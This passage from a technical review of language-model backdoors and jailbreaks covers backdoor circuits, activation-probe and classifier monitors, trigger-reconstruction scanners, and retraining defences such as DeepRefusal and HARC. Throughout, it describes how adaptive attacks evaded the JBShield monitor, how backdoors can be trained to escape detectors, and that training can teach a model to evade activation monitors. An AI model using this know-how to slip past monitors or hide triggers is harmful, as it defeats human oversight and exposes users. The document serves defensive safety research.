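That would fit the Gaperon triggers, which seem to have their own recogniser but then rely on components the model ordinarily uses for language. It isn't proof, because the clean remainder makes up 99.6% of the model, so nearly any set of units would fall mostly inside it. Lasnier and colleagues ran a more informative test by comparing two short lists of heads. *SafeSeek* provides little evidence against reused components.

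The same method found a safety circuit in the unmodified Llama model. Removing 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the other units raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. When only a smaller set of heads and 1.38% of the other units were left running, the model produced no harmful answers. This result is weaker evidence, since a model stripped down that far might be safe only because it can't write anything useful.

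*SafeSeek* doesn't measure the overlap between the safety circuit and any backdoor circuit. The circuit for the harmful-compliance trigger would be the obvious one to compare, because its effect is the opposite of the safety circuit's. *SafeSeek* has results for both kinds of circuit at the level of single units, so it could have compared them directly.

Safety Circuit Tuning trains only the units in a chosen circuit and freezes the rest. In both models, it reduced the success rate of the refusal backdoor to 0% and left at least 94% of the parameters unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 0%, so the circuit method's advantage was efficiency. Training Llama to be more helpful lowered the share of harmless answers to a set of harmful requests from 94.5% to 93.8% with the circuit method and to 89.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The method needs examples with the trigger to find a backdoor's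 circuit, so a defender can't use it on an unknown trigger.

### How much backdoors share with one another

Backdoors appear to work through the same broad stages. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that triggers leave distinctive patterns in the attention heads and outputs of many poisoned models. But ordinary instructions go through such stages too, so this overlap is weak evidence of a common cause.

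Different attacks could plausibly reuse the same components, but the evidence comes mainly from language triggers. *SafeSeek* located circuits for three backdoors in the same model but didn't compare them. Hughes and colleagues removed parts of their models and found signs that models store different backdoors in different ways. Cutting half the attention heads or MLP layers lowered the average success rate of refusal-suppressing backdoors from about 21% to 10% or 7%. The rate for negative-tone backdoors fell from 46% to 26%, but it rose to between 61% and 81% when the researchers cut 90%, perhaps because the judge misclassified badly damaged text as negative.

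The general damage was large in both cases. Knowledge scores fell from 0.58 to about 0.44, and guessing would score 0.25, so the models lost roughly 40% of their advantage over guessing. The refusal backdoors were only somewhat more fragile than the models' general knowledge, so it is doubtful that they occupy a small separate part of the network.

Other side effects varied with the planted behaviour. Backdoors that suppressed refusal lowered scores on a test of truthfulness, while the two kinds that changed tone raised them. Hughes and colleagues also trained some models to keep their activity on ordinary prompts close to that of the original model. Most of the negative-tone backdoors still formed under this constraint, but the average success rate of refusal-suppressing backdoors fell from 39% to 9%. Suppressing refusal, unlike changing tone, seems to require a change that also affects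 prompts without the trigger.

For common features, the best evidence is Mahmoud and colleagues' steering across several fine-tuned backdoors. Some of it may well survive better controls. 

However, the weight-edited backdoor and the one tied to the year 2027 show that not all backdoors share these features. An attacker may also be able to prevent the overlap. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a test backdoor trained with a penalty if the model's internal activity when it produces the planted sentence matches its activity when it writes that sentence normally. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore probably tends to produce the common features, and a detector that relies on them will miss backdoors planted in other ways.

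### How much backdoors share with jailbreaks

A backdoor trigger for harmful compliance and a jailbreak must both change how the answer begins. The signal gathers near the end of the prompt for both the French trigger that Kulumba and colleagues traced and the optimised suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied. The two attacks share these stages, but an ordinary request would go through them too.

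Both attacks also have to affect the same choice between refusing and complying, so they probably share some components. Qi and colleagues weakened a planted trigger by penalising changes to the first few output tokens, which supports this. Nobody has yet compared the heads or units that a harmful trigger needs with those that a jailbreak disturbs, so how much they share is unknown.

The evidence on shared features is thin and mixed. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop version of the *ToxScreen* study, reports that the activation vectors behind backdoors consistently differ from those behind the same bad behaviour without a trigger. The results for ρ agree. However, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, found that a backdoor in Llama 2 7B lowered activity along the refusal direction in 95 of 100 matched pairs, by about 4% on average.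 Optimised suffixes also suppress this direction, as *Revisiting JBShield* recounts, but the 4% drop may be only a by-product of whatever makes the model comply.

Chua and colleagues measured different patterns for different types of jailbreak, so a trigger could also resemble one type and not another. To test this, researchers could run successful role-play prompts, rewritten requests and optimised suffixes on the clean Qwen3-8B and check whether Mahmoud and colleagues' five features shift, using failed jailbreaks and a harmless fine-tune as controls. If turning the features down also stopped those jailbreaks without disrupting harmless answers, that would be the first direct evidence that jailbreaks and backdoors share features.

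## Trials of detectors: monitors on running models and scans of finished ones

A defender can detect an attack without knowing exactly how it works, as long as the attack reliably produces some sign inside the model. Defenders can therefore use detection even while it is unclear how much jailbreaks and backdoors have in common. A monitor checks for such signs while the model is running and can stop an answer partway through. A scan checks a finished model for a backdoor, ideally before anyone relies on the model.

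### How a monitor reads internal activity

Many monitors are probes. The model computes its internal activity anyway, and at each token the probe turns that activity, h, into a score and then a probability:

score = w · h + b

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, joining the activity of all the model's layers into one long vector. Probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

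The training labels cover whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange can begin with an ordinary question. If harmful and harmless exchanges start the same way, standard training pushes the probe towards 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the error at each token by e raised to the probe's score for that token. If one token in a harmful exchange scores −4 and another scores 3, the first gets less than 0.1% of the weight, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which suits a monitor that stops the answer at the first alarm.

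During training they also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't cause an alarm by itself. For example, with a window of four tokens, scores of −3, −3, 5 and −3 average −1, which gives a probability of 27%, while the 5 alone would give 99%.

The main advantage of probes is that they need little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

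A probe like this adds a second link from harm to refusal, outside the model. If a jailbreak breaks the model's own link but leaves its representation of harm intact, as Chua and colleagues found with persona prompts, the probe can still raise an alarm. If a prompt hides the harm, a monitor that keeps reading during the answer may still detect it there.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Nearly all prompts to a popular chat service are harmless, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts, and 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack. A million prompts then include 100 attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 prompts cause 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 106.

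The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the last few points of the detection rate. The table keeps the other two numbers fixed.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million prompts | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 1 in 527 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1 in 6 |

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. A defender can raise the alarm threshold, which usually means missing more attacks, or send flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate check instead of refusing them straight away.

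### Fifteen refusal readings

JBShield, an earlier monitor, checks the last token of a prompt for two concepts, harmful content and signs of a known type of jailbreak. It reads each concept at one layer and raises an alarm only if both readings are high. Its developers reported that in some settings no attack succeeded. In May 2026, *Revisiting JBShield* found that an attacker who knows the alarm rule can defeat the monitor. Up to 53% of the resulting attack prompts got a harmful answer from Llama-3-8B without being detected.

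The same researchers propose a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the cosine similarity between the residual vector and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers they call a fingerprint. They recorded fingerprints for 100 harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful ones, and RTV flags a prompt whose fingerprint fits neither group, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks. It is designed to ignore plain harmful requests because the model should refuse those without help.

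RTV uses the Mahalanobis distance to decide whether a fingerprint fits a group:

distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the new fingerprint, μ is the group's average, and Σ describes how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. Suppose there are only two readings, which usually rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. The distance is 1.03 if both are one standard deviation above average, but 4.47 if one is that far above and the other that far below, although the straight-line distance is the same. An attack that changes the refusal reading at one layer but not at another therefore stands out.

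RTV takes the distance to the nearer group and raises an alarm if it is above a threshold that about 5% of the ordinary prompts exceed. At that setting, it caught all 164 prompts built to evade JBShield. With a stricter threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, it caught 81% of those prompts. Its AUROC on them was 0.99. The table shows detection rates at the 5% setting for some other attacks, with 50 prompts per attack.

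| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN (readable prompts from a search program) | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 77% | 58% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Base64 encoding | 97% | 100% |

JBShield had an advantage in this comparison because it was given 30 examples of each type of attack and told which type it was facing. RTV had neither, so its results on translated and encoded prompts are impressive. Its weakness on PAIR fits Chua and colleagues' finding that PAIR prompts left the refusal direction active in a closely related model. Such prompts could resemble plain harmful requests, which RTV doesn't flag. *Revisiting JBShield* instead attributes the weakness to PAIR prompts looking too much like harmless ones.

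The researchers then gave attackers full knowledge of RTV, including its threshold. The stronger of two attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Overcoming the model's refusal was still easy, but evading the detector at the same time was hard. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the two aims, but the aims shouldn't conflict along this direction, because lowering refusal normally makes a prompt look more like a harmless one there. A better explanation is that an attacker who controls the reading at one layer has much less control over the reading at a later one. The researchers observed that the attack prompts lay between the harmful and harmless groups at layer 18 but moved back towards the harmful group by layer 32.

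The 7% is probably a lower bound, because most attempts used nearly all of their 600 steps and an attacker could run more. All the tests used one model. The harmless test prompts also came from the same collection of simple instructions as the calibration prompts, whereas real users paste in code, contracts and half-finished stories, many of which could fit neither group. Even if the false-alarm rate stayed at 5% on real traffic, RTV would need a second check.

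### Classifiers on a commercial model

Anthropic's system has that second check. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the first version, which had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Its developers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written constitution of permitted and forbidden content. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that version needed 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Attackers could also exploit it because neither classifier saw the prompt and the answer together.

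Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the answer in the context of the prompt, one batch of tokens at a time, as the model writes. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front to pass suspicious exchanges to the larger one, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

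final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Besides acting as a low-compute filter, the probe therefore carries slightly more than half the weight in the final decision. The researchers had tested a similar combination on about 7,000 attack exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks at a setting that refused 0.1% of ordinary chats. That nearly matched the Haiku classifier, and the two together did much better than either one. Their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did, so one could often catch what the other missed. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

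The table compares the four systems. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
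| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no attack that made the model answer all eight questions in that much detail.

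The ranking by robustness is much less certain. At the two-classifier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one or two high-risk attacks, so finding one doesn't show that the probe made the system stronger. The three newer designs together had 8 high-risk attacks in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. This is fair evidence that reading prompts and answers together helps, although the systems protected different models, and the questions and rewards for testers also changed.

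The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, as the last column shows. Most of the drop from the original 0.38% had already happened in the researchers' own version of the older design. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. Some of the flagged requests were presumably real attacks, so the share of harmless requests flagged is lower still. If 1 request in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught 95% of them, just under a fifth of its alarms would be correct, far more than 1 in 106. But the classifiers cover only one narrow group of subjects, and false alarms would probably be harder to keep this low with a monitor for every kind of harm.

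### Monitors in production

Human testing may also understate what attackers can do. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an automated search for jailbreaks that matches the combined findings of its bug bounty participants. The company marked this goal complete in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. Attackers could presumably automate their searches too, so hours of human effort are becoming a less useful measure of a safeguard.

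Developers now monitor a model's internal activity for misbehaviour by the model itself as well as for misuse. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. As in Anthropic's classifiers, the probes run before checks that take more resources.

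In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic wants more monitoring of models' internal activity because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. A monitor that reads only their text may therefore miss more. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into words, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is compatible with the results for the weapons classifiers, because the probe there has labelled examples of one well-defined kind of harm and a separate classifier to back it up, while a monitor for misaligned behaviour has to recognise problems that nobody has labelled in advance.

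### Catching a backdoor as it activates

Monitors can also look for backdoors. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used simple probes to detect when a sleeper agent is about to switch to its planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that these probes reached an AUROC above 0.99, and that some were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting texts that contained no information about the trigger.

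This result suggested that a defender might need neither the trigger nor any poisoned data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* points out that, in practice, somebody still has to supply prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe of this kind can raise an alarm when an attacker uses the trigger, but it can't show beforehand that a model is clean.

Tests on a wider range of backdoors have also been less encouraging. When Mahmoud and colleagues transferred a classifier from one backdoor to others, its performance ranged from barely better than chance to fairly good. The sleeper agents may have been easy cases, since their developers had trained them to behave very differently when the trigger appeared. Training can also teach a model to evade a monitor that reads its activity.

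### Reconstructing a trigger from leaked training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files. It requires no knowledge of the trigger, no training and no gradients, but it assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues' gradient searches never found a planted trigger, so narrowing down the candidates first is valuable.

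The scanner narrows them down by exploiting memorisation. A poisoned model often reproduces its training data when given only the template tokens that normally come before a user's message. The Microsoft researchers found that it reproduces poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner collects 510 such outputs, using different sampling settings, then looks for recurring pieces of text with a method biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

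The next step is to put each candidate piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measure three signs of a trigger:

- Attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate is low, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.
- The model becomes unusually certain of its next tokens.
- The tokens of its normal answer become improbable.

Entropy measures the second sign. If only two next tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy falls to 0.06. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence lowers entropy much more than one that produces insecure code, because there are many ways to write insecure code.

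The researchers call the first sign attention hijacking, but it differs from what Ben-Tov and colleagues found in jailbreak suffixes. A suffix dominates the information that the template tokens take in through attention, whereas in the poisoned models the words after the trigger hardly attend to the trigger.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates to see whether any changes the model's behaviour. The recovered text needn't match the trigger exactly. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

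Most of the tests used a backdoor that makes a model repeat one hateful sentence. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. On a harder backdoor, which makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year, it found a working trigger in five of six models, though one of those triggers looked nothing like the planted one. The table compares the scanner with two earlier methods on the fixed-sentence backdoor. BAIT tries to reconstruct the text that a backdoor produces. ICLScan checks how easily a model picks up a fake backdoor from examples in its prompt, and its user must know the planted behaviour.

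| Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M (6) | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B (6) | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (12) | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The advantage over BAIT may be smaller than it looks. BAIT's percentages match whole numbers of models out of 7 and 13, but not out of 6 and 12, so its rates may include one extra model in each group. If so, each method found ten backdoors on Llama.

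The 41 models also lack variety, because they all have the same planted behaviour and most differ only in the base model, fine-tuning method or random seed. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. On a site hosting many thousands of models, presumably nearly all clean, the base-rate problem would arise again.

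The last step, which gives the final verdict, also requires a test suited to the planted behaviour, although the scanner can search for a trigger without knowing that behaviour. The researchers used one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, based on a program that checks code for vulnerabilities. They reasonably say that others could design scores for further behaviours.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model, and cannot be used on models available only through an online service.

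A later test suggests that triggers without fixed wording may be a serious gap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's leaking step, with one sampling setting instead of the full scanner's 510. Still, a scanner that looks for repeated strings is likely to find few when the trigger is a topic and a tone.

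### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, from November 2026, describes a way to scan a suspicious model without running it. The defender needs the model's weights, the base model it came from, and about six clean fine-tunes of the same base, one of which serves as a reference. The clean models don't need to have learned the same task.

The idea is that a model which has learned to watch for a token must have changed the matrices that first read it. The method subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspicious model's, giving a matrix of differences, ΔW. It then measures how strongly this matrix acts on each token in the vocabulary:

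salience = length of (ΔW × x)

Here x is the vector that normally reaches that layer when the token appears, which the method obtains from the trusted base model. This number is nearly useless by itself, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens every time. The salience scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its usual range:

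z = (salience − average salience in clean models) / (standard deviation in clean models)

Suppose one token has a salience of 2.0, and clean models average 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z is 0.5, which is unremarkable. Another token has a salience of only 0.3, but clean models average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its z is 5 and it is far more suspicious. The method calculates z for the attention and MLP matrices of several early layers, takes each token's highest value, and reports the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters.

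The test backdoor made a model agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a country's capital whenever a two-word trigger phrase came first. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with correct answers, so a method that only detected unusual openings could return a decoy and fail. The rule, fixed before the final tests, named a token from the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The 14 models had only six different trigger phrases between them, but luck can't explain naming a correct token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 every time.

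The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor. At first, two of six clean models caused false alarms because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which shows that a harmless difference in training can look suspicious. After the weight differences were rescaled, both false alarms disappeared and the scores still detected every backdoored model in that test. Six clean models give an even less reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate than Microsoft's 13.

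The method fails against an attacker who knows the statistic and trains the backdoor to avoid it, and the backdoor still works just as well. The method may also fail on larger models. None of the tested models had more than about half a billion parameters, and the AUROC of an earlier weight-based detector fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, so the trace may be much fainter when an attacker poisons a few hundred documents in a huge collection.

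A scan of the weights can reveal a trigger without locating the backdoor. When the researcher restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method still ranked the trigger first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* found a similar difference between features that detect a trigger and features that control it. A defender who recovers a suspicious word should therefore test it on the model in a safe environment, and can't rely on resetting the weights that revealed it to remove the backdoor.

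## Trials of retraining and editing: changing the pathway itself

A monitor or a scan can detect an attack, but it leaves the weakness in the model. A developer who controls the weights can train the model further until the attack stops working. Against jailbreaks, developers usually try to make the model refuse even when a prompt disrupts the normal link from harm to refusal. Against backdoors, they try to remove a link that the attacker added, often without knowing the trigger.

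### Two methods from 2024

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training both train a model's internal activity directly, instead of only its answers. With circuit breakers, a developer fine-tunes the model until its internal activity on harmful content is at right angles to the original model's on the same content. The model then can't continue the harmful answer and often writes gibberish. In latent adversarial training, a program disturbs the internal activity to make the model misbehave, and the model learns to behave well despite the disturbance.

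Later attacks exposed weaknesses in both methods. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that CodeAttack, which disguises harmful requests as programming tasks, still worked nearly half the time on versions of Llama-3-8B trained with either method. Latent adversarial training also gave almost no protection once the researchers removed the refusal direction.

Researchers disagree about how much circuit breakers damage a model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method drove fluency close to zero in three of four models. However, the researchers rated fluency on answers to harmful requests, for which the method is meant to produce something like gibberish. When Chua and colleagues trained circuit breakers into Llama-3.1-8B, the model scored 0.774 on a conversation benchmark, slightly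 above the original model's 0.755. The damage may therefore be mostly limited to harmful requests, though a user whose harmless request sets off the circuit breaker would still get nonsense instead of a polite refusal.

### Training with the refusal direction missing

Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, is based on the finding that many jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction. They remove that direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway, instead of collecting jailbreak prompts.

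They first estimate the refusal direction, v, as a difference in means and keep it fixed. During fine-tuning, they change the activity h at each layer and token to

new h = h − Q × M × (h · v)v

Q is drawn at random for each layer and M for each token, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The direction is removed only where both are 1, which is a quarter of layer-token pairs on average at the preferred p of 0.5. The method applies this to the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs as well as to the residual stream.

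The training data combines harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with normal answers. In some of the harmful examples, the answer already contains 20 to 25 harmful tokens before the refusal begins, an idea taken from Qi and colleagues. The loss is

loss = 0.2 × average of −log p(refusal | harmful request and harmful opening) + 0.8 × average of −log p(wanted answer | request)

The model can lower this loss only by refusing based on the information that remains after the random removals. Training used 2,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples, plus 500 to discourage needless refusals, and took about 45 minutes on one processor. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. In it, "refusal training" means ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

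| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| CodeAttack | 87.1% | 58.8% | 45.7% | 49.2% | 0.2% |
| Optimised suffixes | 24.0% | 62.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Forced harmful opening | 86.8% | 82.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Refusal direction removed | 92.5% | 83.5% | 1.2% | 91.0% | 0.2% |
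| Original model's refusal direction removed | 92.5% | 70.8% | 48.0% | 87.5% | 0.4% |

The protection also carried over to Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, without any training specific to those languages. The success rates of harmful requests to Llama-3-8B in these languages fell from 20–29% to below 1%. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are nearly parallel across languages.

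Results on other models were more mixed. CodeAttack still worked 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B, compared with 86.5% before training and 15.4% with circuit breakers. Removing the refusal direction worked 36.9% of the time on Llama-2-7B, down from 90.4% before training. Only Gemma-7B did about as well as Llama-3.

The best evidence that the random removal matters comes from varying p while keeping the training data the same. The last column is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

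| p | CodeAttack | Optimised suffixes | Refusal direction removed | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 22.0% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, CodeAttack almost never succeeds, yet the model still depends heavily on the refusal direction, so learning to refuse without that direction can't fully explain its resistance. Training under random disturbance may also strengthen the original refusal signal. The harmful openings in the training data separately protect against forced openings, which worked 83.7% of the time without them.

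Llama-3's general knowledge score barely changed, from 63.8 to 63.6, while its school mathematics score fell from 75.4 to 72.4. Its score on a conversation benchmark fell proportionally more, from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, and the other three models lost between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Ordinary refusal training caused similar losses, so much of the damage probably comes from the training data.

The method's effect on needless refusals is harder to judge. The rates were 29.0% for Llama-3, 21.5% for Llama-2, 8.5% for Mistral and 30.5% for Gemma, but Xie and colleagues give no figures for the original models. They also took the extra training examples from the same two collections as the test prompts, so the rates could be higher on unfamiliar harmless requests.

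### Training harmfulness and refusal to rise together

HARC, which Chua and colleagues based on their measurements of jailbreaks, targets the link between harm and refusal more directly. It trains the model so that harmful text activates both the harm and refusal directions, in the prompt and in the answer.

The researchers take the four directions from those measurements and choose the layers where the two concepts are most distinct from each other but each concept has a similar direction in prompt and answer. Training starts with two layers and grows to four, which end up being layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B. If a and b are the cosine similarities of the model's activity with the harmfulness and refusal directions, the coupling loss is

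- for harmful text: max(0, 0.5 − a) + max(0, 0.5 − b)
- for harmless text: max(0, a) + max(0, b)

A harmful prompt with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training raises only its refusal activity. A harmless prompt with a = −0.2 and b = 0.1 has a loss of 0.1. The full objective is

loss = prompt coupling + answer coupling + 10 × (change in next-token probabilities on harmless answers) + refusal loss

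The refusal loss rewards the model for explicitly refusing harmful requests, and the heavily weighted third term keeps its behaviour on harmless ones close to the original. Training runs for 4,000 steps. The model's activity changes during training, so the program re-estimates the directions every 200 steps, mixing 30% of each new estimate with 70% of the old one.

The term "coupling" overstates what the loss does. The loss only adds a requirement for each direction, and a model could meet both without either signal causing the other. After training, however, the two directions were more similar in the chosen layers, and persona prompts and PAIR's rewritten requests activated both, as plain harmful requests do.

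Attack success in these results is the average of a judge's 1-to-5 ratings of the answers, which Chua and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If every answer got a 3, the score would be 0.5 even though no answer fully complied. The table compares the original models with plain fine-tuning on the same data and with HARC. PAP rewrites requests to make them more persuasive, and DeepInception places them in nested fiction.

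| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Plain fine-tuning | HARC | Qwen-2.5-7B: original | Plain fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.157 | 0.140 |
| PAP | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.275 | 0.040 |
| DeepInception | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.340 |
| Needless refusals (XSTest) | 0.109 | 0.239 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.339 | 0.026 |
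| Needless refusals (CoCoNot) | 0.074 | 0.275 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.409 | 0.042 |
| Average ability | 0.668 | 0.647 | 0.670 | 0.714 | 0.630 | 0.717 |

Plain fine-tuning already stops most PAIR, PAP and DeepInception prompts, so HARC's clearest advantage is that it does this without making the model less capable or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Part of that advantage comes from the loss term that preserves harmless behaviour. Training with only that term and the refusal loss cut the average harm score over PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack from 0.492 to 0.233 in Llama and from 0.631 to 0.400 in Qwen. Adding both coupling losses lowered it to 0.120 in Llama and 0.173 in Qwen.

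There is little evidence that the model needs coupling in both the prompt and the answer. In Llama, coupling only one of them gave an average of 0.120 or 0.113, depending on which was coupled. In Qwen, coupling only the prompt gave 0.147, better than the full method. The full method had the fewest needless refusals, but in Llama it needlessly refused only about one fewer test prompt than prompt-only coupling did.

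CodeAttack remains the main weakness, and its prompts still resemble harmless ones inside the trained models. Chua and colleagues attribute this to a weak training signal when activity is nearly at right angles to both directions. That can't be right, because a cosine changes fastest at right angles. They also suggest, more convincingly, that HARC strengthens a harm signal the model already has, and that CodeAttack prompts produce very little of it. DeepRefusal did far better against CodeAttack on Llama-3-8B, but the two studies used different models and scores.

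### Steering with features that jailbreaks change

Assogba and colleagues left the weights alone and used SAE features to choose a correction that they add while the model runs. They started with pairs consisting of a harmful request and a jailbreak that contains it word for word. For each feature, they calculated

difference = (average activity on the request alone) − (average activity on the same words inside the jailbreak)

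A positive difference means that the jailbreak weakened the feature. They discarded features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect style, and used a statistical test to keep only consistent changes. Then they ranked the rest by

rank score = size of the median difference / standard deviation of the differences

A feature with a median difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 2. One with a median difference of 4 and a standard deviation of 8 scores only 0.5 because its change, though larger, is much less reliable. The method shifts the highest-ranked features by their average differences, multiplied by a chosen strength.

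Since features add up, all these shifts combine into one fixed vector. The SAE is needed only to choose this vector, and the finished defence is ordinary steering at one layer.

The researchers tested Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They chose features using five jailbreak templates, then tested the method on those five, another template, six attacks that split up or rewrite the request, and PAIR. For the same loss of ability, the method made all four models safer than plain difference-in-means steering did, including on unfamiliar attacks. Latent adversarial training reached higher peak safety in three of the four models, but a developer can't adjust its strength after training.

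Effective protection usually required tens to hundreds of features. This may explain why earlier attempts with a handful of features did poorly, and it suggests that the difference between a refused request and a successful jailbreak involves many of an SAE's features. The features were selected using a word-by-word comparison and a statistical ranking. In Llama, dropping either step gave a worse balance of safety and ability, and dropping both made ability collapse.

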